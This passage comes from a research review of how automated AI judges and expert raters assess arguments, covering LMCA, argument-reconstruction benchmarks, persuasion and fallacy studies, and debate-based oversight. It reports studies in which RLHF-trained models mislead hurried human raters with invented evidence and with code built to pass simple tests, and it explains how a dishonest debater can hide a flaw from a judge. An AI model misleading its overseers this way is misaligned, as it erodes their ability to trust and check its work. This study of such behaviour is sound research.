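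Under the LMCA rubric, a bad example does not normally lower a critique's strength, but it can if it changes what the original point most plausibly means. Suppose a critique of rent control reads: "Rent control can shrink the supply of rented homes. For instance, when a city caps rents, more landlords rush to let their flats." The first sentence is a familiar objection, but the second describes the opposite effect, so a rater who stopped after the first would give the critique too much credit.

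A reconstruction could make this mistake harder to notice. GAAR's faithfulness judge treats supporting examples as unnecessary, so the engine might keep the claim about supply and drop the sentence about landlords. The evaluator would then see a competent objection but not the evidence that its author didn't understand it.

### More than one faithful reading

Someone says, "Don't eat that mushroom, it's red." The implicit premise could be that all red mushrooms are poisonous, which is false, or that enough of them are poisonous that nobody should eat one without identifying it, which is true. Both readings fit the words, but only the second makes the argument sound. A charitable reader would choose the second. An engine that returned the first would give the evaluator no sign of the alternative.

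Readers may also disagree about the conclusion. One LMCA position is a blog post by Caspar Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where, when or who one is. The post begins with a pragmatist principle that connects beliefs to action. Some raters took the post's conclusion to be that reasoning about self-locating beliefs matters even to someone sympathetic to pragmatism. Others thought the post had several conclusions, including this one and the claim that pragmatism is compelling.

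One critique targets the pragmatist principle. This objection is central if the post is defending pragmatism, but matters much less if the post is only about what follows for people who already lean that way. Cooper and colleagues report that the choice of conclusion significantly changed how central the critique was, and so how much damage it appeared to do.

Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an argument can have several faithful reconstructions, and they mention this as a weakness of training a model to reproduce just one. Basing a verdict on just one has the same weakness. An evaluator could instead generate several reconstructions and judge each one. If the verdicts agree, the choice of reconstruction doesn't matter. If they differ, the evaluator can report which premise the verdict depends on, and perhaps ask the author what they meant.

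### Testing models on moral arguments

Because an argument can have several good reconstructions, it is also difficult to measure how well models reconstruct arguments. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues ran into this problem in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026), with a benchmark based on three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model extracted the arguments, and expert review removed about a third of them, for instance because a paraphrase was unfaithful or the premises didn't support the conclusion.

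Some questions give the premises and ask for the conclusion, and others do the reverse. One question of the first kind describes an imaginary machine that would guarantee its user maximum pleasure but cut them off from reality. The premises are that refusing the machine would be irrational if only pleasure and pain mattered, and that refusing it is not irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own. The model should conclude that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value.

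An automated judge compares the model's list of claims with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's claims that match, and recall is the share of the reference claims that the model found. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference answer has one claim and the model lists five possible conclusions, one of them right, its precision is 0.2 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.33.

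The twelve models that Kierans and colleagues tested scored between 0.39 and 0.51. On average, they scored about 0.08 higher on finding premises than on finding conclusions. To see whether models were refusing to engage with moral theories, the team looked through the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it attempted every task. It lost points because it often listed several conclusions where the reference had one, and sometimes stated a more general conclusion than the reference did.

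A model also lost points when it split a claim in two. If the reference claim was "deception and breaking promises are wrong", the model might list "deception is wrong" and "breaking promises is wrong" separately. The judge compared each half with the whole claim, found no match, and gave an entirely correct answer a score of 0.

Kierans and colleagues then changed the task in three ways and tested a newer group of five models.

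| Change to the task | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| State how many premises to list | Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.49 to 0.67 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Remove the source excerpt when asking for a conclusion | Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.13 to 0.27. GPT-5.1 rose from 0.54 to 0.68 when the question named the theory. Claude models changed little |
| Explain what counts as an argument and a conclusion | Three models gained 0.07 to 0.11 when the question named the theory. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve |

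A fourth instruction, to give only the most likely conclusion, raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20, because a model that gives one conclusion gets no credit if that conclusion is wrong.

Kierans and colleagues conclude that much of the original shortfall came from the format and wording of the task rather than an inability to reason. The split claims and the gains from a clearer explanation support this. The gains from stating the number of premises are harder to interpret, because the number is both a hint and a formatting instruction. Someone reconstructing an argument from a real text has to work out how many premises it needs, and the unnecessary premises in Ryu and colleagues' data suggest that software often gets this wrong.

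Format does not explain every difference between models. When the team gave all five the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58, but GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09. Most of its lead came from questions about conclusions, where it scored 0.73 and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.52. The automated judge may favour some styles of answer, because it agreed only moderately with a human rater (a kappa of about 0.52) and the team chose it by checking its verdicts on answers from just two other models. Without a human score for comparison, it is unclear whether 0.58 is poor or close to what an expert would get.

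The result without the excerpt matters most for judging real texts. The arguments are famous, and Kierans and colleagues think the models reconstructed them from memory. Suppose a student writes an essay on the pleasure machine and leaves out the claim that refusing it can be rational. A model that relies on memory might supply the missing premise and give the student credit for the textbook argument. The benchmark cannot detect this mistake because the textbook argument is the right answer to every question.

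## Why do people and automated judges accept flawed arguments?

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on LMCA by overrating a weak critique of an argument about Aunt Dahlia. The argument tries to derive an "ought" from an "is", and the critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, whereas Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

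The premise is only about what she believes, and someone can accept it without sharing her belief, just as a geographer can accept that Tom believes the Earth is flat without accepting any claim about the Earth's shape. The same complaint does apply to the other premise, that all her beliefs are true, because anyone who accepts it must also accept her moral views.

Cooper and colleagues reproduce the reasoning that Opus 4 wrote before its verdict. The model correctly identified the premise as a description of a belief, but still concluded that it "smuggles in normative content", which it called a well-known fallacy. This critique resembles a good objection because many attempts to get an "ought" from an "is" do hide a moral claim in a premise. It fails here because the premise only describes a belief, and Opus 4 did not check whether someone could accept it and reject the moral claim. Cooper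 and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much reasoning.

### Worthless critiques with high scores

The untuned Qwen model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the nearly worthless critiques written by models and 10% of those written by humans. These rates give a better idea of how often judges make such mistakes than a single verdict from a 2025 model does. The two suggested causes are the fluent style of model-written critiques and the LMCA team's selection of critiques that earlier judges had overrated.

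Neither explanation seems complete. Rewording the critiques hardly changed Qwen's ratings, so it was not reacting to particular phrases, although a reworded critique can sound just as confident as the original. The selection was fairly weak, since nobody picked critiques specifically to fool Qwen. Selection also cannot explain why Qwen gave the human-written critiques an average of 0.62 when the expert had given them almost nothing. The model-written critiques averaged 0.72. Qwen evidently overrated bad critiques in general.

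Qwen gave these ratings without writing out any reasoning first. This may have made little difference, because its ranking error was only slightly lower with reasoning (0.100) than without it (0.108).

### What a plausible explanation does to a judge

Every critique in LMCA makes a different point, so it is hard to separate the effect of sounding plausible from the effect of what the critique argues. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated them by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the text beside it. The 14 judges were multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and chose a verdict from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". One question was which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per person.

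The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Another model wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words supporting each answer, right or wrong. As controls, the team used generic filler and reasoning taken from a different question.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
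| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Filler did not have this effect, so the judges were responding to apparent support for the particular answer. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with filler.

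In this study, an ordinary justification misled automated judges as much as an argument designed to persuade them. The persuasive versions used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. The model that wrote them had to keep the evidence from the original reasoning, so they offered much the same support with rhetoric added. The rhetoric seems to have made no difference, since techniques that three model raters scored as more rhetorical misled the judges no more than plainer ones did.

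### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

The judges also rejected fewer right answers when they saw an explanation. This matters because a judge that starts accepting more wrong answers may have lowered its threshold for accepting any answer, or it may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, which treats a judge as forming an impression of each answer and accepting those above a threshold. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and R is the share of right answers it rejects, then:

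- threshold: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]
- discrimination: d′ = z(W) − z(R)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and smaller shares give negative numbers. A lower c means that the judge accepts more readily, and a higher d′ means that it distinguishes right from wrong better. For one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were:

| | W | R | c | d′ |
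|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.6% | 20.7% | −0.53 | 0.58 |
| Plain justification | 17.7% | 4.8% | −1.30 | 0.74 |

When answers came with a justification, this judge accepted far more of the wrong ones. It also accepted most of the right answers it had previously rejected, so its discrimination improved slightly. Across the 14 judges, the threshold for accepting an answer (c) fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on which of the three kinds of plausible explanation was given. The average change in discrimination (d′) was between +0.04 and +0.09, too small to distinguish from no change.

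The problem is therefore hard to see in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the extra right answers accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Those extra right answers are little help to someone using a judge to catch errors. A lower threshold is a form of leniency, which also appears when models grade mathematical proofs.

A judge whose threshold for accepting answers has dropped should be easier to correct than one that has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it only needs a stricter threshold. Instructing judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect varied, raising one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowering another's by 1.0.

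Two proprietary judges rejected more wrong answers when they were given explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%, and it rejected slightly fewer right answers, so it became better at telling the two apart. But filler also produced an improvement, so it is doubtful that Luna made much use of the explanations' content, and plausible explanations did mislead it on a separate set of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, but it also rejected slightly more right answers. Filler had much the same effect on it, so it may have made little use of the explanations.

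Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from accepting a wrong one. On 70 easy questions, which they answered correctly 93.2% of the time when asked directly, they rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of these questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by about seven percentage points when the wrong answers came with a persuasive explanation.

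The experiment used questions about pictures, where a judge can check a claim by looking. The size of the effect may be different for long arguments in prose, where no picture contradicts the text. Cai and colleagues also ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the main results don't show how those models would do with long reasoning switched on. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

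### Fallacies that change a model's mind

The judges in that experiment gave only one verdict, whereas *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated bad arguments could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it could already answer correctly. Its benchmark, LoFa (short for "logical fallacy"), has 1,952 factual questions and 19,492 arguments for wrong answers, covering ten kinds of fallacy. One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen. A hasty generalisation for the wrong answer is that sand is mostly silicon dioxide, so the main element must be silicon.

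The test has three steps:

1. The tester asks the question, and continues only if the model answers correctly.
2. The tester states the false claim without any support. If the model accepts it, the test ends.
3. The tester presents a fallacious argument for the claim and asks the question again, for up to three rounds.

The score is the share of cases reaching step 3 in which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after three rounds. A model that changes its answer to "I'm not sure" still counts as having resisted. The first two steps keep the score from penalising a model for ignorance or for believing anything it is told.

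| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Straw man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 26% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77% | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 56% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 87% | 85% |

Within the Llama family, larger models resisted better overall, but even the largest usually failed to resist equivocation, which uses a word in two senses as if it had one. GPT-4's main weakness was the appeal to authority, which it resisted only 39% of the time on one of the four question sets and between 71% and 79% of the time on the others. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points on the set where it scored 39%, but made it slightly more vulnerable to appeals to authority.

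Shen and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to fallacies that distract from or distort the question, and better at resisting faulty reasoning or evidence. Their figures only partly support this. They count personal attacks and red herrings (irrelevant points that divert attention) as distractions, but the largest Llama model resisted these about 90% and 89% of the time, respectively. It was vulnerable mainly to equivocation and straw men.

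It is also unclear whether the fallacies persuaded the models. Shen and colleagues built the arguments from true facts taken from Wikipedia and false ones invented by another model. A model may have changed its answer because it accepted the invented facts, not the faulty inference. Step 2 cannot rule this out because it presents the false claim without evidence. A better comparison would have put the same invented facts into a valid argument. If models changed their answers just as often, their error would be accepting false premises.

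The models are also old for late 2026. Shen and colleagues queried the closed ones between May and July 2025, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already well behind the best models. The scores are better evidence that a model can answer a question correctly and still get it wrong in an argument than of how often current models do this.

### People with too little time

Human readers also accept wrong answers when the arguments for them sound good, and training a model on their approval could make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If raters sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards the model for sounding right even when it is wrong.

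Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 35 people recruited online and ten engineering and computer science students. The online recruits had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so few people could have finished one in that time. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

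| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely increased the share of correct outputs, but people approved the models' outputs more often. On the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers by inventing or cherry-picking evidence and by making consistent arguments with subtle causal errors. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study showed that people mostly relied on such tests.

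The study soon became a standard example of ordinary training producing misleading models, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training was highly unusual. On the reading task, the code cut the stories so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Neither model could usually tell which answer was right, so training could only teach the model to sound convincing.

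Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table, using a newer model that reasoned step by step and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance. The missing text seems to explain most of the failure to learn correct answers. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

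A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many companies have to shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates real people, who have no time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, because a rater who skims a passage is in a similar position to one who never sees it. But a rater who skims can still check a quotation against the story and penalise an invented one, which a reward model without the story cannot do.

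The dispute does not undermine the human results for the outputs people saw. Hurried readers accepted more wrong answers from models that had learned to argue without the information needed to check the truth. The study by Wen and colleagues is much weaker evidence that RLHF has this effect when developers give models that information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the effect is as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

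### Flaws that nobody can find

More time would have helped the people checking answers about a passage, because the evidence was in the text. Other arguments would mislead even a reader with plenty of time and help from an expert arguing the other side. Barnes and Christiano found such arguments while testing debate, a method in which two debaters argue before a judge who knows less than they do. The debaters break an argument into smaller claims, focus on one they dispute, and repeat this until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check. The hope was that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument.

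In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite (not prime) but extremely hard to factor. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime and picks some number X below that square root:

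1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its square root.
3. Therefore, RSA-2048 is prime.

The argument is valid, and the honest debater can prove the conclusion false, so at least one premise must be false. But they can't say which. Anyone who could reliably pick the false premise could find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range.

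In what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, an honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere in an argument, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound one. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in a sound argument of the same length.

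They concede that a judge might recognize the flaw in the RSA example, since proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. Their main evidence comes from debates between people on physics questions, where dishonest debaters built similar arguments in ordinary language. These debaters chose a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. They then argued for the sub-claim and used it to support the answer. After many repetitions, the argument for a wrong answer relies on several false claims, and the debater need not know which ones are false.

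Honest arguments can also be long, so judges can't identify these flawed ones by length alone. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison had reached 20 to 30 claims before they were complete. Experts often know something through experience or concepts that a layperson lacks, so explaining their reasons in simple steps can take a very long argument. Cooper and colleagues think the problem is at least as relevant in philosophy, and they included LMCA's clarity rating partly to address it.

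### Making the accuser point to an error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the debaters' roles. One debater, the prover, breaks the main claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

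In the RSA example, the estimator could give both premises fairly low probabilities. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these probabilities was too low, but it can't locate the factors either. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins and the judge does not accept the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover.

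However, the estimator can also reject some good arguments by slightly doubting every step. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be true, its conclusion has a probability of about 90% when each step is given 0.9999, but only about 37% when each is given 0.999. Hardly anyone could tell which estimate is right for a given step, but the choice determines whether the conclusion is judged likely.

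The proof that an honest prover can win requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to software review, where a programmer can supply enough tests that the code looks reliable even if the reviewer has some doubts about each test. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but if every available argument is unstable, the method rejects the claim even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safer error, since the method can't tell true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable.

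An early version of the paper on prover-estimator debate defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected it. The theorem still applies only to debaters who play well under stated assumptions, and it does not show that training will produce such debaters. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post announcing the work, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the formal achievement but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break arguments into parts.

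## How do experts and automated judges compare on disputed questions?

When a question has no answer key, the main check on an automated judge is whether careful people reach the same verdict. If two experts score the same critique 0.2 and 0.8, a model that scores it 0.5 is not obviously worse than either expert, so any comparison has to start with how well the experts agree with each other.

### How closely the LMCA raters agreed

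Cooper and colleagues measured this on 52 critiques of 19 positions, chosen at random from LMCA. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, while a fifth rater did the first 43 and a sixth did the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements. They were instructed to change a rating only because of a point about the position or critique, not just because others disagreed.

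The test used LMCA's second measure, which gives half the weight to the overall rating and is 0 when the ratings are identical. On the critique of approval voting described earlier, Cooper and one other rater were 0.01 apart. On the critique about freedom and missing legs, Cooper and Oesterheld were 0.40 apart. Claude Opus 4's misjudgment of the critique about Aunt Dahlia measured 0.73.

Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the final mean ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, and on nearly all the critiques that had caused large disagreements, no two raters were still more than 0.3 apart. The earlier figures are better evidence of independent agreement, because raters can also persuade one another of a mistake during eight hours of discussion. Even those figures slightly overstate agreement, since each rater's own final scores are part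 of the mean.

Some of the initial disagreement came from oversight. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and her distance from the final mean fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best automated judges' verdicts as she rechecked, but felt they helped much less than looking again.

### What the raters disagreed about

Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the position or critique differently, or had different views on how much detail a refutation needs. For example, when a critic names a real problem in one sentence and leaves readers to work out why it matters, one rater may give credit for the point while another thinks the critic has not yet made it. Less often, raters disagreed about whether a line of argument was right. Large gaps on correctness usually arose because someone had estimated by eye what share of the critique's claims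 were true and got it wrong.

Cooper and colleagues also found that strength scores between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to set precisely. When two raters differed by less than 0.3 in this range, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason for the difference. They usually could when one score was 0.01 and the other was 0.1. A model that gives 0.45 where an expert gave 0.60 has therefore not clearly made a mistake.

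Three disagreements stayed large after the discussion. In the case about freedom, all four raters agreed about the critique's target and gave it 1 for centrality, but Cooper gave it 0.34 for correctness while the others gave it between 0.90 and 0.95. The critique makes claims about what is intuitive, and the raters did not find its example equally compelling. The critique of forced ethnic mixing also got 1 for centrality from everyone, and its correctness scores were fairly close, from 0.75 to 0.87. Its strength scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, depending on how far each rater thought the objection was already "priced in". In the third case, the raters still found each other's readings of the text implausible.

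### GPT-5 compared with a second expert

OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best model on LMCA in September 2025. On the 52 test critiques, it was 0.169 from the final mean, further than any of the raters had been before their discussion. Cooper and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with each of the three main second raters on a larger set, using Cooper's first ratings as the reference.

| Second rater | Critiques rated by both | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
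|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Every second rater was closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, although the margins of error overlap in Kastner's case. Slips in Cooper's first ratings account for part of these distances. On the 52 test critiques, a judge that matched the final mean every time would still have been 0.126 from those first ratings, while GPT-5 was 0.206 away. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance but had not reached it.

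A model can rank critiques better than another model does even when its ratings are further from the expert's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered critiques of the same position fairly well, with a ranking error of 0.118, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5 and 0.173 for random ratings, but its ratings were 0.375 from Cooper's on the second measure. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model than GPT-5, was closer to her ratings, at 0.312, but its ranking error of 0.152 was not much better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore be the better of the two for choosing the best of several critiques.

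### Scores in 2026

Models have improved since then. In a small test for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050, well below GPT-5's 0.080. The two tests used different sets of critiques, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks. LMCA counts for 60% of the score. ACCoRD counts for 20% and tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example by checking that it never assigns "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench counts for the remaining 20% and has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, many of them about agents who face accurate predictions of their own behaviour.

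On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. The team estimates that the highest achievable score is about 91, because a judge that scored 85 on LMCA, the estimated maximum, and 100 on the other two benchmarks would get 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

By the same arithmetic, Opus 5 must score at least 56 on LMCA. Perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute only 40 points, so at least 33.6 must come from LMCA. According to Cooper and colleagues, the best LMCA scores are still well below 85. DTBench has little room left for improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA scores to start levelling off around August 2027.

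### What a ceiling of 85 means

LMCA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and noise in the expert ratings keeps the highest achievable score below 100. Suppose that each expert's rating is the critique's true quality plus random noise, and that the noise is independent and equally large across experts. If two experts' ratings correlate at ρ, a judge that always gave the true quality would correlate with either expert at √ρ. A maximum score of 85 then corresponds to ρ = 0.85², or about 0.72. In this simple model, a judge that scored above 72 would predict an expert's ratings better than a second expert does, but it could still improve until it reached 85.

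The estimate of 85 is rough. Epoch AI reports that it is based on a subset of around 50 critiques that four to six people rated. The calculation above also assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If they all share a mistake, comparing their ratings makes it look like true quality, and a model that avoided it would lose points. The ceiling is a limit on agreement with these raters, so a judge could in principle be more accurate than they are but score lower.

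### What a small group of raters can establish

The raters have a lot in common. The four who rated all 52 test critiques belong to the team that built the dataset at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Oesterheld also wrote most of the DTBench questions and Cooper checked them all, so the index depends heavily on the judgment of two people. ACCoRD depends less on their views, but it tests consistency, and a perfectly consistent model can still be wrong.

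The raters worked carefully, spending at least several minutes on each rating and sometimes more than half an hour, according to the team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. Their results show that people this careful can apply the rubric similarly, and that GPT-5 differed from the raters more than the raters differed from one another. A larger but less careful group could not have shown this, because the noise in its ratings would have hidden the difference.

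But a small group can't show that philosophers with other training and commitments would give the same ratings. In Tobia's experiment, theists and atheists tended to favour different versions of the ontological argument. If he had recruited only theists, the ratings would have agreed more, and he couldn't have seen the influence of belief. A better test for LMCA would have outsiders rate the same 52 critiques, preferably people who reject views the current raters share.

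### Shared insight, shared taste and shared error

An expert and a model may give an argument the same rating because they both understood what is right or wrong with it, because they like the same kind of writing or objection, or because they missed the same flaw. The agreement score rises by the same amount in each case.

Some LMCA results suggest that raters' judgments reflect insight. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion still agreed closely about the critique's strength, which would be surprising if they were only rewarding critiques they sympathised with. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tests models for one kind of taste, a preference for certain English phrasing, by translating critiques into Mandarin. On one set of held-out critiques, the untrained Qwen model had a ranking error of 0.098 on the translations and 0.111 on the originals, so its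 ranking evidently did not depend much on English style. However, translation would not remove a preference for a certain type of objection or a mistake about the subject.

### Debate speeches

Taste has more influence when graders give a single score to a whole performance. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches that IBM researchers had collected to evaluate an automatic debating system. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The rating covers argument strength as well as style, relevance and organisation.

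Researchers used weighted kappa to measure agreement between pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced one person with a model and measured agreement again. Some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with people even more closely. The stronger models also ranked the sources of the speeches in roughly the same order as people did.

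The automated judges gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by machines. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, much as people did, but it gave speeches from GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating for those speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging over fifteen people may smooth out extreme scores. That could explain why fewer individual speeches get very low human scores, but it cannot explain the two-point gap, because averaging each speech's ratings first does not change the overall mean for a group of speeches.

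Without a ground truth, we can't tell whether the models scored the speeches too low or the people scored them too high. GPT-2's speeches may flow well but make weak arguments, in which case a judge concerned with logic should give them lower scores. On LMCA, by contrast, the untrained Qwen model gave worthless critiques much higher scores than the expert did. Users therefore can't correct automated judges in general by shifting their scores by a fixed amount.

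The team then had five of the best judges score new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five preferred these to the speeches by human experts. Two of the judges came from other developers, Anthropic and Meta, so favouritism towards a developer's own models cannot be the whole explanation. The judges may have been rewarding the layout, because the human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. No people scored the new speeches, so the study does not show whether human listeners would share the preference.

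### Comparing arguments in pairs

Asking about logic and persuasiveness separately might keep a judge from confusing the two. Ocampo and colleagues tried this with 12 open-weight models and 13,952 pairs of short arguments on 20 topics. For each pair, the model chose the better argument or declared a tie, separately for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. A crowdworker had already judged each pair in the same way. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama given three example comparisons per topic, agreed with the crowdworkers 53% of the time. The reported kappa is 0.493, which Ocampo and colleagues call moderate.

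That kappa is hard to interpret because the reported kappas must come from a nonstandard calculation. Under the standard formula, random answers should get about 0, and a judge that always gives the same answer gets exactly 0, because it agrees with people only as often as chance predicts. In the same results, random answers get 0.286, and always choosing the first argument gets between 0.41 and 0.44. The crowdworkers chose the first argument about 47% of the time, the second about 40%, and a tie otherwise. If Llama chose each option as often as they did, chance agreement would be about 40% and the standard kappa would be (0.53 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.22.

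Llama looks better when judged by its rankings, since many noisy comparisons can still produce a useful ranking. When Ocampo and colleagues turned all the comparisons into strength scores, Llama's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with those based on the crowdworkers' choices, compared with 0.10 for always choosing the first argument.

Some of the disagreement must come from the human judgments. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two would have agreed. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer as Llama on 72% of pairs but matched the crowdworkers on only 50%. Perhaps both models responded to features that a hurried crowdworker missed. They may also have learned the same tendencies from similar training data, and their agreement is consistent with either explanation.

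It is also unclear whether the separate questions measured different qualities. Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectical quality. Such similar figures would be expected if the crowdworkers, the model or both had based all three scores on a general impression, but the similarity does not prove that they did.

### Counterexamples to definitions

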